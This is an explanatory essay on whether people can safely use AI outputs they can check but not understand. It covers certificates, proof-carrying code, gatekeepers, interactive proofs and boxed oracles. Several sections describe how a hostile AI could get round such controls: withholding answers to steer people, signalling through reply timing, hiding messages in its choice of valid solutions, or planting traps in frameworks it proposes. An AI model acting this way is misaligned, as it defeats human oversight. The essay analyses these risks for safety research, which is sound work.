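# Is it enough to check an AI's results without understanding them?

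## Checking a result and understanding it

Many problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. Some proposals for safe artificial intelligence rely on this difference. A powerful AI system would work only on technical problems and have no model of human minds or behaviour, and people would use an answer only if a simple program had confirmed it. Such a system could produce answers that no person understands, and researchers disagree about whether people could use them safely. Part of the disagreement depends on what "understand" means, and an old piece of arithmetic helps to distinguish the possible meanings.

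### A factorisation and its check

In October 1903 Frank Nelson Cole, a mathematician at Columbia University, presented this equation to the American Mathematical Society:

2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

According to the Mathematical Association of America, Cole worked out 2^67 − 1 on the board without speaking, then multiplied its two factors and got the same number. Years later he said that finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays".

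Cole's audience needed only multiplication to confirm the result, but the multiplication didn't show them how he had found the factors. Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, describes the search. He compiled a table of "quadratic remainders", numbers that differ from some perfect square by a multiple of the number under study. Each remainder rules out about half of the possible factors, so two dozen of them reduce sixteen million candidates to one or two. Cole searched the first sixteen million natural numbers this way and found no factors. He then tried to write 2^67 − 1 as a difference of two squares, x² − y², because any such difference splits into (x − y)(x + y). He succeeded with x = 381,015,982,504 and y = 380,822,274,783. How he found so many remainders is still an open question, according to an unfinished online reconstruction, *How Cole factored 2^67 − 1 in 1903*,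 but the multiplication confirms the factors without an answer to it.

A *specification* states exactly what a result must satisfy before people accept it. In Cole's case, the result must be two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 2^67 − 1. *Verification* means establishing that a result meets its specification. A *certificate* is data that comes with a result and lets a simple program, the *checker*, confirm that the result meets the specification. If the result is only the claim that 2^67 − 1 is not prime, Cole's two factors are the certificate and a multiplication routine is the checker.

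Before Cole's paper, the French mathematician Édouard Lucas had announced that, by his calculations, neither 2^67 − 1 nor 2^89 − 1 was prime. His method, as Cole notes, can determine whether a number is prime without finding any factors, so Lucas's readers had to trust him or repeat the work. He was right about 2^67 − 1 but wrong about 2^89 − 1, which Ralph Powers found to be prime in 1911.

McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, argue that software for complex tasks should always supply certificates. The program returns a witness along with its output, and a checker accepts the output only if the witness proves it is right for the given input. One of their examples is a program that decides whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that every link joins points of different colours. If they can, the witness is such a colouring. If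 not, it is a closed loop with an odd number of links. Colours have to alternate around a loop, so an odd loop would force some point to have both. The user need not know how the program found the loop, or even that every network that can't be coloured this way contains one. But McConnell and colleagues require that the user can easily see why the witness proves the output, and they consider a simple checker insufficient without this.

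*Validation* means establishing that the specification, and so the result, serves people's purpose. If Cole's audience had wanted the complete list of prime factors, multiplication would have been too weak a test, because it would accept a pair of factors even if one of them could be broken down further. (Both of Cole's numbers are prime, but showing that takes other tests.) The same specification is enough for someone who only wants to know whether 2^67 − 1 is prime. The checker runs identically in both cases because only the purpose differs. Engineers also treat verification and validation as separate jobs.

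### Four things a person might understand

Here, *comprehension*, or understanding, means grasping why a result holds, well enough to explain it, predict where it fails and adapt it. In ordinary speech, someone who says they understand a result may mean that they understand the question, the answer, why the answer holds, or the consequences of using it, and a person can understand some of these without the rest.

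Lucas's readers had the question and an answer but no reason they could inspect. A clerk who multiplied Cole's factors would have had a complete proof that the number is composite, and might still have had no idea why anyone cared. (Numbers of this form had attracted attention since Marin Mersenne published some mistaken claims about them in 1644.)

A person can also understand the reason for a result only in part. Every factor of 2^67 − 1 must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 67, and of 1 or 7 when divided by 8, as both of Cole's factors do. Someone who knows this understands something about why the factors look as they do, though not why they are these particular numbers. Multiplying the factors together teaches a person nothing that would help with the next number in the series, but someone who has followed Cole's method could at least make a start on it.

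Knowing the consequences of a result is separate from checking it or understanding its proof. In the RSA encryption scheme, the owner of a key publishes the product of two large primes and keeps the primes secret. Pomerance recalls in *A Tale of Two Sieves* that a magazine column of the 1970s estimated a 129-digit RSA challenge number to be safe for 40 quadrillion years; by 1994 a method he invented had factored it. Those factors are checked in the same way as Cole's, though the check is longer. But anyone who factors a number that is in use as a key can also read the owner's messages. A mathematician could follow the question, the answer and the proof without knowing that the number was anybody's key, and a bank's security officer who understood none of the method could still know exactly how the factorisation would harm the bank.

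The statement "nobody understands this result" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of the four is missing. With a very long machine proof, for instance, the question and the answer may each fit on one line while the reason is too long for anyone to read.

### Systems with no model of people

A *human-blind system* is an AI system that its developers restrict to a technical domain and build without a model of human minds or behaviour. *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an influential argument for work in this direction. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad rather than narrow ability. Most safety research at the time instead tried to make AI systems learn what people want, which puts a model of people at the centre of the design.

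Their main reason is that reviewers' approval is weaker evidence of a good result when the AI can model the reviewers. Suppose an AGI designs a mass transit system for a new city, and the design looks good to its reviewers. If the AGI has no model of people, it had no means of aiming at their approval, so the design probably is good. If it has such a model, it may have found a design that suits the reviewers better than the city. Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose half of all candidate designs are good, and every good design looks good. If one bad design in ten also looks good, the probability that a design that passes review is good is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. If knowledge of the reviewers raises that share to eight in ten, the probability falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%, even though the reviewers have done the same work.

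Kumar and Garrabrant concede that some of the problem remains even when the system doesn't model humans. When developers repeatedly reject flawed designs and debug the system, they select for versions whose flaws they fail to notice. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than in a system that optimises against a model of its reviewers.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. If an error makes a system pursue the wrong objective without limit, the result seems less terrible when the objective is about abstract puzzles than when it is about people and has its sign reversed. A system with a good psychological model of its operators is better placed to deceive them or find loopholes they overlook. And if a system accurately encodes human values and cares about them, outsiders can extract concessions from it by threatening those values. The two remaining reasons are more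 speculative. A detailed model of a person might be able to suffer, and a system that predicts agents might come to contain agents with goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models add only a little to the last risk.

Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that some existing methods would still work for training such a system if developers replaced the human feedback with a purely algorithmic source. They list systems with clear formal specifications among the approaches that need no human model. Factoring fits this description well, since a program can check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them, without relying on anyone's opinion. So does Go, which a program can learn by playing itself under the rules, though even abstract puzzles carry some information about the people who set them. A transit system fits much less well because it exists for passengers, and Kumar and Garrabrant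 admit that one can hardly specify the task without some model of them.

### The loss of oversight

In a February 2021 conversation, Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, put a different objection to Garrabrant. He argued that leaving out human models also removes human oversight of the system's thinking. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is the edited transcript.

The argument starts with trainers' choice between rewarding a system only for its results and also rewarding it for how it reaches them. Feedback on results can be almost free of information about people. To give feedback on reasoning, someone has to approve of some steps and not others, and Shah doubted that there is any correct, human-independent way to do so. The feedback would therefore contain a lot of information about the people giving it, and the system would pick that information up. Developers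 who want to keep that information out have to forgo feedback on reasoning, and then training directly constrains only the answers. The loss is greatest in technical fields. Shah guessed that in physics, feedback on reasoning might multiply the human information in a system tenfold (he said that he had made the number up), while in marketing it would hardly matter because the task already involves so much information about people.

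Garrabrant largely accepted this, but replied that human models make a system harder to inspect. He thought that with perhaps twenty years of work, researchers might learn to distinguish a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people. He saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models people to serve them from one that models people to manipulate them. A ban on all human modelling would at least give inspectors a rule they could enforce.

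Shah and Garrabrant disagreed more about the prospects of each approach than about the structure of the problem. Shah agreed that a human-blind system somewhat above human ability could be the safer kind. He found one far above that level more frightening, since a system with goals might want resources and therefore have reason to learn quickly about the outside world and the people in it. He judged human oversight more than a hundred times as likely to work as the human-blind approach. Garrabrant also thought the human-blind approach unlikely to succeed, but he wanted research on both because their risks differ in kind. These are judgements two experts gave in conversation, without experimental evidence. Whatever the odds, developers who give up feedback on a system's reasoning rely more heavily on checking its results.

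### Explanations without a listener

Research on automated planning suggests why a human-blind system would explain its answers badly, so asking it for explanations may not make up the loss. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, observe that earlier planning systems mostly justified their plans in terms of their own model of the task. They call this a soliloquy. Their alternative uses two models, the system's and the listener's. A plan puzzles the listener when it is best under the system's model but not under the listener's. The system explains the plan by finding changes to the listener's model that would make the plan best there too.

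A route planner might send a driver the long way round because a bridge is closed. The useful explanation is "the bridge is closed", but the planner can pick that fact out of the thousands in its map only if it has some model of what the driver already believes. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still describes the approach in these terms and traces it to theory of mind, the psychologists' name for the ability to attribute beliefs to others. A human-blind system lacks this ability, so it can print every step of its derivation but has no basis for choosing the steps that a particular reader needs.

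A system can explain its results without a full model of the listener, but most ways of doing so still rely on some information about people. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) replaces the full model with a simpler learned one that is just good enough to select short explanations. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) covers systems that learn from users' feedback which explanations work, and so acquire a small human model. The book also considers an easier method, assuming that the listener holds a simplified version of the system's own model. A human-blind system could perhaps use that method if its designers fixed the level of simplification in advance, but its explanations would then be written for a standard reader and not adjusted for the actual one. Developers could also leave the explaining to a separate system.

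### From intention to use

The factoring example leaves out much of what happens when people use an AI system's answer in the world. The transit case includes the full chain. It begins with an intention, such as getting residents to work quickly. Someone turns this into a formal statement, perhaps an average journey under thirty minutes within a fixed budget. A track plan doesn't contain journey times, so the statement depends on a *world model*, a mathematical description of what would happen if the city built the plan. The AI system returns a design with a certificate, the checker confirms that the design meets the statement according to the model, and the city builds it.

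Each link can fail while the others hold. The formal statement may omit something residents care about, such as noise at night. The world model may assume that people will stay where they live now, when they will move closer to the new stations. The checker may have a bug. The finished railway may also have a *side effect*, a consequence outside the specification, such as the ruin of the bus companies. The certificate concerns only the link between the design and the formal statement.

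Kumar and Garrabrant see the main difficulties of a human-blind system as specifying its task and deciding how to use its results. People have to turn a vague task into an exact one by themselves, or with tools that also lack human models, and explicit specifications usually leave out things people care about. They also point out that a solution to theorem proving or to atomically precise manufacturing would not obviously lead to a good future, because someone still has to decide what to do with it.

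The main views about unexplained answers differ over what people need to understand. On one view, nobody has to understand why a result holds once it has passed a sound check against an exact statement. A stricter view is that someone must understand the result itself, because a person who knows why a design works can notice that the statement or the world model was wrong, which a checker cannot do. On an intermediate view, people must understand the question and the world model but not the answer, because a certificate is only as reliable as the statement and the model behind it.

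## The case that checking is enough

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Tegmark and the AI researcher Omohundro argue that people can safely use the work of an AI they neither understand nor trust if it comes with a mathematical proof that it is safe. No system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, and checking a proof is far easier than finding one. People could therefore demand a proof of safety with every program or action an AI recommends, and the check would work just as well if the AI was confused or hostile.

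Supporters of this approach would place a program called a *gatekeeper* between the AI and the world. People give the AI an exact problem statement. The AI uses any method it has and returns a solution with a certificate, which is a proof that the solution satisfies the statement. The gatekeeper checks the proof and lets the solution through only if the proof is valid. The AI needs no goals of its own and no freedom to act, because people who want a problem solved need only the solution.

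Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the specification, with AI help to make sure that it leaves out nothing they want, and to provide the proof checker without AI involvement. The AI can discover the algorithm, write the code and find the proof. The checker can be very small. A verifier for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, takes 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. It can check any proof in standard set theory, which is enough for mainstream mathematics.

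A gatekeeper would also ease Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about designs that merely look good to their reviewers. A sound checker never accepts a design that violates the specification, so knowing the reviewers doesn't help the AI get such a design accepted. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to be able to persuade, bribe and blackmail people. They also think that against such a system, evidence is easy to fake and only proof deserves complete trust.

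Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof can guarantee safety. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that holds in every structure satisfying a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. From this and the fact that computers have finitely many states, they infer that if some safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a capable enemy may find. The inference works for a machine whose description is complete, since one could in principle check every state the machine can reach. It is less secure for physical systems, which people can describe only approximately. Tegmark and Omohundro list bounding the errors in such descriptions among the problems still to solve.

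### Proof-carrying code

The design has a working precedent in *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. An operating system's kernel, its core program, can sometimes save time by running users' small programs inside itself, but a faulty or malicious one could corrupt the whole machine. Proof-carrying code therefore requires each program to come with a proof that it is safe to run. A digital signature would show only who wrote the program, and as Necula (1997) points out in *Proof-Carrying Code*, even trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously.

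Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, work through a small example. A kernel keeps a table in which each entry consists of a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both words of its own entry, but it may write to the data word only if the tag isn't zero. A user submits a program of seven instructions that adds 1 to the data word when the tag permits. The procedure is as follows:

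1. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy. It contains the rules for memory access, the axioms that proofs may use, and a promise about the state of the machine when the kernel starts the program.
2. The user's software works backwards from the last instruction and collects the conditions under which every memory access is legal. Here they amount to one formula: from any promised starting state, both words are readable, and the data word is writable whenever the tag isn't zero.
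3. The user's software proves the formula and attaches the proof to the program.
4. The kernel derives the formula afresh from the program it has received, then checks that the attached proof proves that formula.
5. If the check succeeds, the kernel runs the program as often as it likes without further checks.

Because the kernel derives the formula itself, nobody can get a program through by attaching a valid proof of some easier statement. If someone alters the program on the way, the formula normally changes and the attached proof no longer proves it. If the altered program still passes, it still obeys the policy.

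Necula and Lee's checker took about five pages of C code. They tried it on four packet filters, programs that select which network messages an application receives. The filters had 8 to 47 instructions, and the checker took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds to check each proof. The filters then ran about ten times as fast as equivalents in a standard system that checks memory accesses while the filter runs. For one filter, the time saved exceeded the time spent checking after 1,200 packets, or little more than a second of traffic on Necula and Lee's network. They describe the theorem prover that found the proofs as a toy, and it sometimes needed human help. This didn't affect safety, because the kernel never relied on the prover.

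According to Necula, the kernel's owner has to trust only the checker and the soundness of the safety policy. A sound policy can still require very little. The policy for packet filters covered memory access, certain registers and termination but placed no condition on the filter's answer, so a filter that rejected every packet would have passed.

### What the argument needs

If an AI takes the place of the user who submits the program, the argument for checking has four premises:

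1. People have stated exactly what a result must satisfy.
2. The rules of proof are sound, so no false statement has a valid proof.
3. The checker applies those rules correctly. It is small enough for people to inspect, and the AI can't alter it.
4. Nothing from the AI reaches the world except results that the checker accepts.

Therefore, every released result meets the specification. None of the premises is about how the AI works or what its goals are. If the AI is mistaken, its proofs fail the check and people lose time. If it is hostile, it can withhold answers or choose which valid ones to give, but it can't get an invalid one accepted.

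To show that the results are also safe to use, the argument needs another premise, that anything that meets the specification is safe in the conditions in which people will use it. This premise must hold for every result that could pass, including results nobody has imagined. It is by far the most demanding of the five premises, and improving the checker does not support it.

People can sometimes make checking easier by asking for less. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to refuse any job that lacks a proof of safety. Specifying what makes a virus dangerous would be very hard, but a biosafety board could keep a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would then only have to confirm that an order is on the list. The drawback is that the machine can't make a useful new sequence until the board has approved it. The scheme still depends on understanding, because someone on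 the board has to know enough about a sequence to approve it.

### Conviction without explanation

Work on interactive proofs shows that a person can be convinced that a claim is true without being given any explanation of why. This answers a possible objection that people who check proofs do gain some understanding, because a proof is itself an explanation.

A *graph* is a set of points with links between some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A claim that two graphs are isomorphic can be supported by showing the relabelling. A claim that they are not isomorphic is true only if every relabelling fails, and even graphs with 20 points have more than 10^18 possible relabellings.

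Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991), in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, describe how a *verifier* with limited computing power can check that two graphs are not isomorphic by questioning a powerful but untrusted *prover*. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs, shuffles its labels at random and sends the result to the prover, who must say which graph the verifier chose. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a sufficiently powerful prover always answers correctly. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. A cheating prover therefore passes k rounds with probability 2^−k, which for k = 40 is about one in a trillion.

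Suppose one graph is a ring of six points and the other is two separate triangles. Every point in either graph has two links, so counting links doesn't distinguish them. The prover can tell them apart because only the ring is all in one piece. But the prover only sends answers such as "first, second, second", which the verifier already knew from her own coin tosses. After forty of these answers, she has overwhelming evidence that the graphs differ but no explanation of why. She could see the reason for herself with six points, but she might not with thousands.

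A dishonest verifier could send a third graph of unknown origin, and she might learn from the answer which of the two graphs it matches. For this sort of reason, Goldreich and colleagues describe the protocol as probably not *zero-knowledge*. A proof is zero-knowledge if a verifier can efficiently compute nothing more after the conversation than she could if a trusted source had simply told her the claim was true. This must hold even for verifiers who break the rules.

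*How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1987) gives a protocol that meets this standard. The prover claims to know a *Hamilton cycle* in a graph, which is a closed route that visits every point exactly once. In each round the prover shuffles the points and locks a description of the graph in boxes. Each point has a box, and each pair of points has a box containing 1 if a link joins them and 0 if not. The verifier then chooses at random whether to have the prover open all the boxes, and check that they describe the right graph, or open only the pair boxes along the cycle, and check that each contains a 1. A prover who doesn't know a cycle can prepare for one demand or the other but not both, and so fails half the time. An honest prover reveals nothing about the cycle, because the verifier sees either a shuffled copy of a graph she already had or a ring of 1s with no clue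 to which points it joins, and she could have produced either by herself.

Blum shows that the same can be done for any theorem with a proof in a standard logical system, given an upper limit on the proof's length. The verifier becomes almost certain that the theorem is true and that the prover knows a proof of it, yet she couldn't prove it to anyone else. In practice encryption replaces the boxes, so the secrecy depends on how hard the encryption is to break. The verifier does know exactly which theorem it is. These protocols let her accept a result without understanding the reason for it, but she still has to understand the question.

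### Questions for an AI in a box

Interactive proofs also let a weak verifier check more than it could with ordinary certificates. Kol, Oshman and Saxena cite the result that a verifier with modest running time can decide any problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and they include finding perfect play in generalised versions of many games. The verifier has to make random choices because without them, as Goldreich and colleagues note, an interactive proof can establish no more than a certificate can.

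One AI safety proposal builds on this result by keeping a powerful, untrusted AI in a "box", a sealed computer whose only outside contact is a verifier program. People would pose a mathematical question, the AI would act as the prover, and only the verdict would leave the box. The question already determines the correct verdict, so the AI can only deliver it or fail to.

People can extract a complete design for a device by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. This answers an objection to the proposal, which was that a bare yes or no is of little use because knowing that a design exists doesn't provide the design. They find the length of the shortest acceptable design by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths. Then they ask whether an acceptable design of that length begins with 0, and settle each later digit the same way. A design of 1,000 binary digits takes a little over 1,000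 questions. One such design is enough to prove a positive answer. Negative answers need interactive proofs because "no acceptable design begins with 0" is a claim about every possible design, like the claim that no relabelling matches two graphs.

The AI can still refuse to answer, which the proposal describes as a possibly fatal weakness. An AI might withhold answers it could give, in order to steer people towards other questions and eventually towards a plan that suits it. It might also send signals by varying how long it takes to reply. People could release every reply at a fixed time, commit to a list of questions in advance, or run several AIs to see whether one is holding back. But they often can't tell how hard a question is, so they can't distinguish refusal from inability. A fixed list also prevents them from following up on what they learn. Nobody knows how much extra computation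 the protocol would require from the AI.

The influence an AI gains by refusing to answer depends on what people do with a partial answer. If they stop at the first refusal and use the digits they have, the AI can choose among roughly 1,000 stopping points, or about 10 bits of information. If they discard everything unless the series is complete, the AI can only choose between giving them the whole design and giving them nothing.

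### Leaving the solver no choice

A gatekeeper that releases whole solutions gives a hostile AI more freedom. If many solutions meet the specification, the AI can pick the one that serves its own ends or encode a hidden message in its choice. With N acceptable solutions and the option of refusing, the choice can carry up to log₂(N + 1) bits, so a million acceptable designs allow about 20 bits. Even Cole's factorisation can carry a yes-or-no message if the writer is free to choose the order of the factors.

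Some advocates of gatekeepers therefore want proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. If only one solution can pass, the AI can either supply it or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit of information. For Cole's factors, requiring the smaller one first is enough to make the solution unique.

For most practical problems, proving that a solution is the only one takes far more work than proving that it is correct. An engineer can prove that a bridge design meets a standard by analysing that design, but proving that no other design does would require an argument about all possible bridges. Such a claim would almost always be false anyway. For example, a programmer can rename a variable and get a different program that does the same job.

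People could limit the AI to one acceptable solution by asking for the shortest, and for the first in alphabetical order if several tie. The AI would then have to prove that nothing shorter works, and no general method can do this for computer programs. The rule may also select a worse solution, because the shortest program will probably leave out any precaution that the specification doesn't require. A weaker requirement would cap the number of acceptable solutions, and a cap of 1,000 would limit the AI's choice to about 10 bits of information. Leaving models of people out of the system may also help, since an AI with no information about its readers has little basis for choosing the valid design that would influence them most.

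When a problem has only one correct answer, the AI has limited influence over the answer, but the answer can still be harmful. For example, an RSA key has only one pair of prime factors, and anyone who knows them can break the encryption. In that case, the danger comes from the question people chose to ask.

### Medicines with no known mechanism

Supporters of checking can also point to medicine, where doctors have long used drugs without knowing how they work. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors prescribed it for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Psychiatrists have used lithium to steady mood since the mid-twentieth century, and researchers still disagree about how it works.

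*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) defends a similar attitude towards medical AI. The most powerful machine-learning systems are often accurate but offer no rationale that a doctor could inspect, and some commentators think it irresponsible to leave decisions to them. London replies that unexplained decisions are already more common in medicine than these critics realise. Fully justifying a recommendation would require showing how it follows from knowledge of causes, which is often incomplete in medicine. In such cases, he argues, being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce it and confirm its accuracy by observation. Other writers on medical ethics still defend the value of systems that doctors can interpret.

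Tegmark and Omohundro compare their scheme to drug approval. A biotech company has to prove to government-appointed experts that a drug meets safety standards, and an AI developer would have to prove that an AI does, with hardware that would not run uncertified code. But "prove" means different things in the two cases, since a drug company gives the drug to patients and measures what happens to them, while a theorem prover derives a formula from axioms.

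A drug trial doesn't need a theory of the body because it tests the drug on real patients. Even if everyone is wrong about how the drug works, researchers can still see whether the patients recover. A proof about a drug would need a mathematical description of the body, and any mistake in the description would carry over into the conclusion. The history of aspirin therefore supports using unexplained results whose effects people have measured, but not results backed only by a proof.

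In other respects a proof is a stronger test than a drug trial. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in a thousand, at the usual 95% confidence level. A proof covers every case its model allows, including the rare one an attacker would look for. A trial is also less reliable for a hostile AI's software than for a drug, because the AI could write software that works properly until the trial is over.

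People could run a trial of a design that has already passed a gatekeeper. The trial would test the specification and the world model, which the gatekeeper relies on but does not check. Doctors who run trials also record symptoms that nobody asked about in advance, such as a rash in a trial of a painkiller, whereas a checker tests only whether a result meets its specification.

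## The case that someone must understand the result

Critics of relying on checks can accept that a sound checker rejects every result that fails its specification. But they argue that a person who understands the result may also notice a *misposed problem*, one whose formal statement differs from the question its authors meant to ask. They add that this person can reuse the idea behind the result, judge whether the result matters, and foresee side effects.

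### Four jobs for comprehension

The argument about misposed problems has three premises. People sometimes write a formal statement that differs from their question. A checker compares results only with the statement, so it accepts a result that exploits the difference. A person who understands why a result holds can see which parts of the statement it depends on, and may recognise one of them as a mistake. If these premises are true, a reader who understands the results will catch some wrong answers that a checker accepts.

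One argument for understanding results is that much of a solution's value comes from reusing its ideas on later problems. To adapt an idea, people need to know which features of the original problem it depended on, and a certificate that the solution is correct may not show them. People who can only check results therefore have to ask for each new answer. A city could run its trains on a certified timetable that nobody understood, but when a line closed for repairs, the planners wouldn't know which departures they could safely move.

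Someone also has to judge which results matter, because a theorem prover can produce endless true statements of no interest, such as 2 + 3 = 5, and all of them pass the check. Useful results differ from these in how they connect to other knowledge and to people's purposes, and critics hold that people see such connections only if they understand the results.

The argument about side effects is that a checker examines only what a result's specification mentions, but using the result also changes other things. Someone who knows how a design works can sometimes predict those changes. For example, an engineer who sees that a factory design draws cooling water from a river will ask where the warm water goes.

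These arguments differ in how strongly they bear on safety. People who can't reuse an idea lose time, but they can ask the AI for another solution. They can often judge whether a theorem matters from its statement, without following the proof. Misposed problems and side effects are more dangerous, because people may act on a harmful result that has passed its check. Even in these cases, we can conclude only that understanding helps, and other methods can catch some of the same problems. A careful review of the problem statement may find the mistake before anyone has a solution, and a field trial can reveal an effect nobody predicted.

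### The provability oracle

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), about how much use a safely restricted AI would be. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob looks for ways it could still do harm. Alice meets his objections with one restriction after another:

1. The AI only answers questions. Bob replies that this depends on giving it a stable goal of doing nothing else, which is hard to state formally.
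2. The AI sits in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link to Earth. Bob suspects that it could influence the radio waves through the currents in its own transistors.
3. The AI runs inside three layers of simulation and has no information about its hardware. Bob answers that it could still manipulate the person who reads its answers.
4. Nobody tells the AI about humans. Bob thinks it might deduce a great deal from its own code.
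5. The AI gives answers of only a few bits, at fixed times. Alice would ask it which of two policies is better for getting the world past the danger from AI. Bob objects that a hostile AI could use its answer to steer events towards a future in which another hostile AI takes over.
6. The AI submits proofs of theorems that people chose in advance, using the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, the standard foundation of mathematics. A verifier outputs 1 or 0, and thermite then destroys the verifier.

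Bob agrees that the last version might work but calls it useless. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, has a proof. Bob asks how the answer would save the world. He concedes that some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead if they had always had such a box. But he says MIRI's own research would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month, because its researchers spend most of their time working out which theorem they want. It is very rare for them to have an exact statement but no idea whether it is true.

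A one-bit answer is less limiting than it looks, because people can extract a whole design through a series of yes-or-no questions. A commenter on the dialogue compares the oracle to a good SAT solver, a program that determines whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Engineers use such solvers to look for faults in chip designs. But neither point resolves Bob's main complaint, because people can extract a design only after they have stated exactly what it must do. Supporters of boxed AI have suggested asking for software, proofs and perhaps molecular machines, but at least one of them admits that the main obstacle is that the most important problems lack mathematical definitions.

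Alice's last idea is to let the AI suggest theorems. Bob worries that the AI could propose a framework for building AI, prove a theorem about it, and hide a trap elsewhere in the framework. Checking the theorem would not reveal the AI's reason for choosing it.

When people fix the question and accept only a one-bit answer, the check covers everything the AI can influence except whether it answers. When the AI supplies a design, the check covers whether the design meets the specification, but not why the AI chose it over others that would also pass. When the AI also supplies the question, people must judge for themselves whether the question is worth asking and the answer is safe to use. Each step makes the system more useful but leaves more of its output unchecked. The dialogue describes this dilemma and concludes that when people spell out how a restricted AI would save the world, they usually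 find that their plan is either not very safe or not very useful.

The dialogue applies a demanding standard of usefulness. A box that advanced parts of mathematics by decades would be very valuable, even if it didn't protect anyone from other AI systems. Bob's estimate for MIRI comes from a field that hasn't settled its basic definitions, and may not carry over to chip design, where engineers often begin with an exact specification. His argument is strongest for new and poorly understood problems.

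### Whether people could check a decisive plan

In 2022 Yudkowsky argued more broadly that people could not check and then safely use any AI output that would accomplish a *pivotal act*, something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. He thinks humanity's survival may require such an act.

He reasons that if people can't perform such an act now, the AI must be relying on facts about the world that they don't know, so they can't work out all the consequences of its plan themselves. If they could foresee every effect of an AI's actions in some domain, the AI would have to be much weaker than people in that domain. He gives the example of showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on physical laws they don't know.

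Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied that this is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He said it doesn't match practical experience in research and development, where checking a solution is much easier than producing one in virtually every field. The thirteenth-century engineers could have tested the machine by switching it on and feeling the air.

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* frames a similar disagreement as one about how easy it generally is to verify solutions, and guesses that Christiano thinks it is easy. Others in the discussion disputed that account of his views. Sceptics of easy checking give the example of a company receiving a large piece of code from a contractor. To verify the code formally, the company has to state what it wants in a formal language, which can take as much work as writing the code. Even then, a security expert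 would distrust the assumptions behind the proof. Sceptics also note that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop, even though anyone can write one that does. Their opponents answer that people need to check only the particular result they are given, and can ask for one that comes with a proof.

Some of the disagreement arises because "check" can mean finding out whether a result does what people wanted or finding out what else it might do. Switching on an air conditioner shows that it cools the room, but not that the refrigerant is harmless. Chemists took more than forty years to discover that the refrigerants of the 1930s damage the ozone layer. Christiano's appeal to experience is convincing for the first kind of check. Yudkowsky's argument concerns the second, and a short test that finds no harm is weak evidence that there is none.

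Yudkowsky's claim is also a problem for the view that someone must understand the result. If a plan depends on facts that people don't know, they can't foresee its consequences by studying it, at least until they learn those facts. On his account, people who insist on understanding would have to refuse the most powerful plans.

### Early critics of program proofs

Computer scientists had a similar dispute about *program verification* long before anyone proposed using it for AI. In the 1970s, its advocates hoped to prove mathematically that programs meet their specifications. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that such proofs would never give people the confidence that proofs of mathematical theorems do.

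De Millo and colleagues argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. The author explains the proof to colleagues, referees read it, and other mathematicians restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in new work. A proof of a program can't go through this process because nobody wants to read it, since even a small program may need dozens of pages of dull formulas. They conclude that such a proof is worthless unless people can read, understand and refine it.

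In "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs", De Millo, Lipton and Perlis imagine a programmer who submits a 300-line program and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED". The programmer then knows that the program is formally correct, but doesn't know the limits within which it will work or what will happen outside them. They also expect this confidence to make failures worse, because designers who believe a system can't fail tend to remove its safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language for verified programs, made no special provision for run-time errors, reasoning that verified programs shouldn't have any.

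Pomerantz (1979), in *Letter to the Editor*, thanked the journal for an article explaining why he, as a manager of business computing, shouldn't look for proofs that his company's programs were correct. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, in a later comment on his own *Letter to the Editor* (1979), credits the article with excellent observations but thinks it reached wrong conclusions about verification. He objects that it offered readers a false choice between sensible engineering without any verification and an unrealistic view that only naive advocates held.

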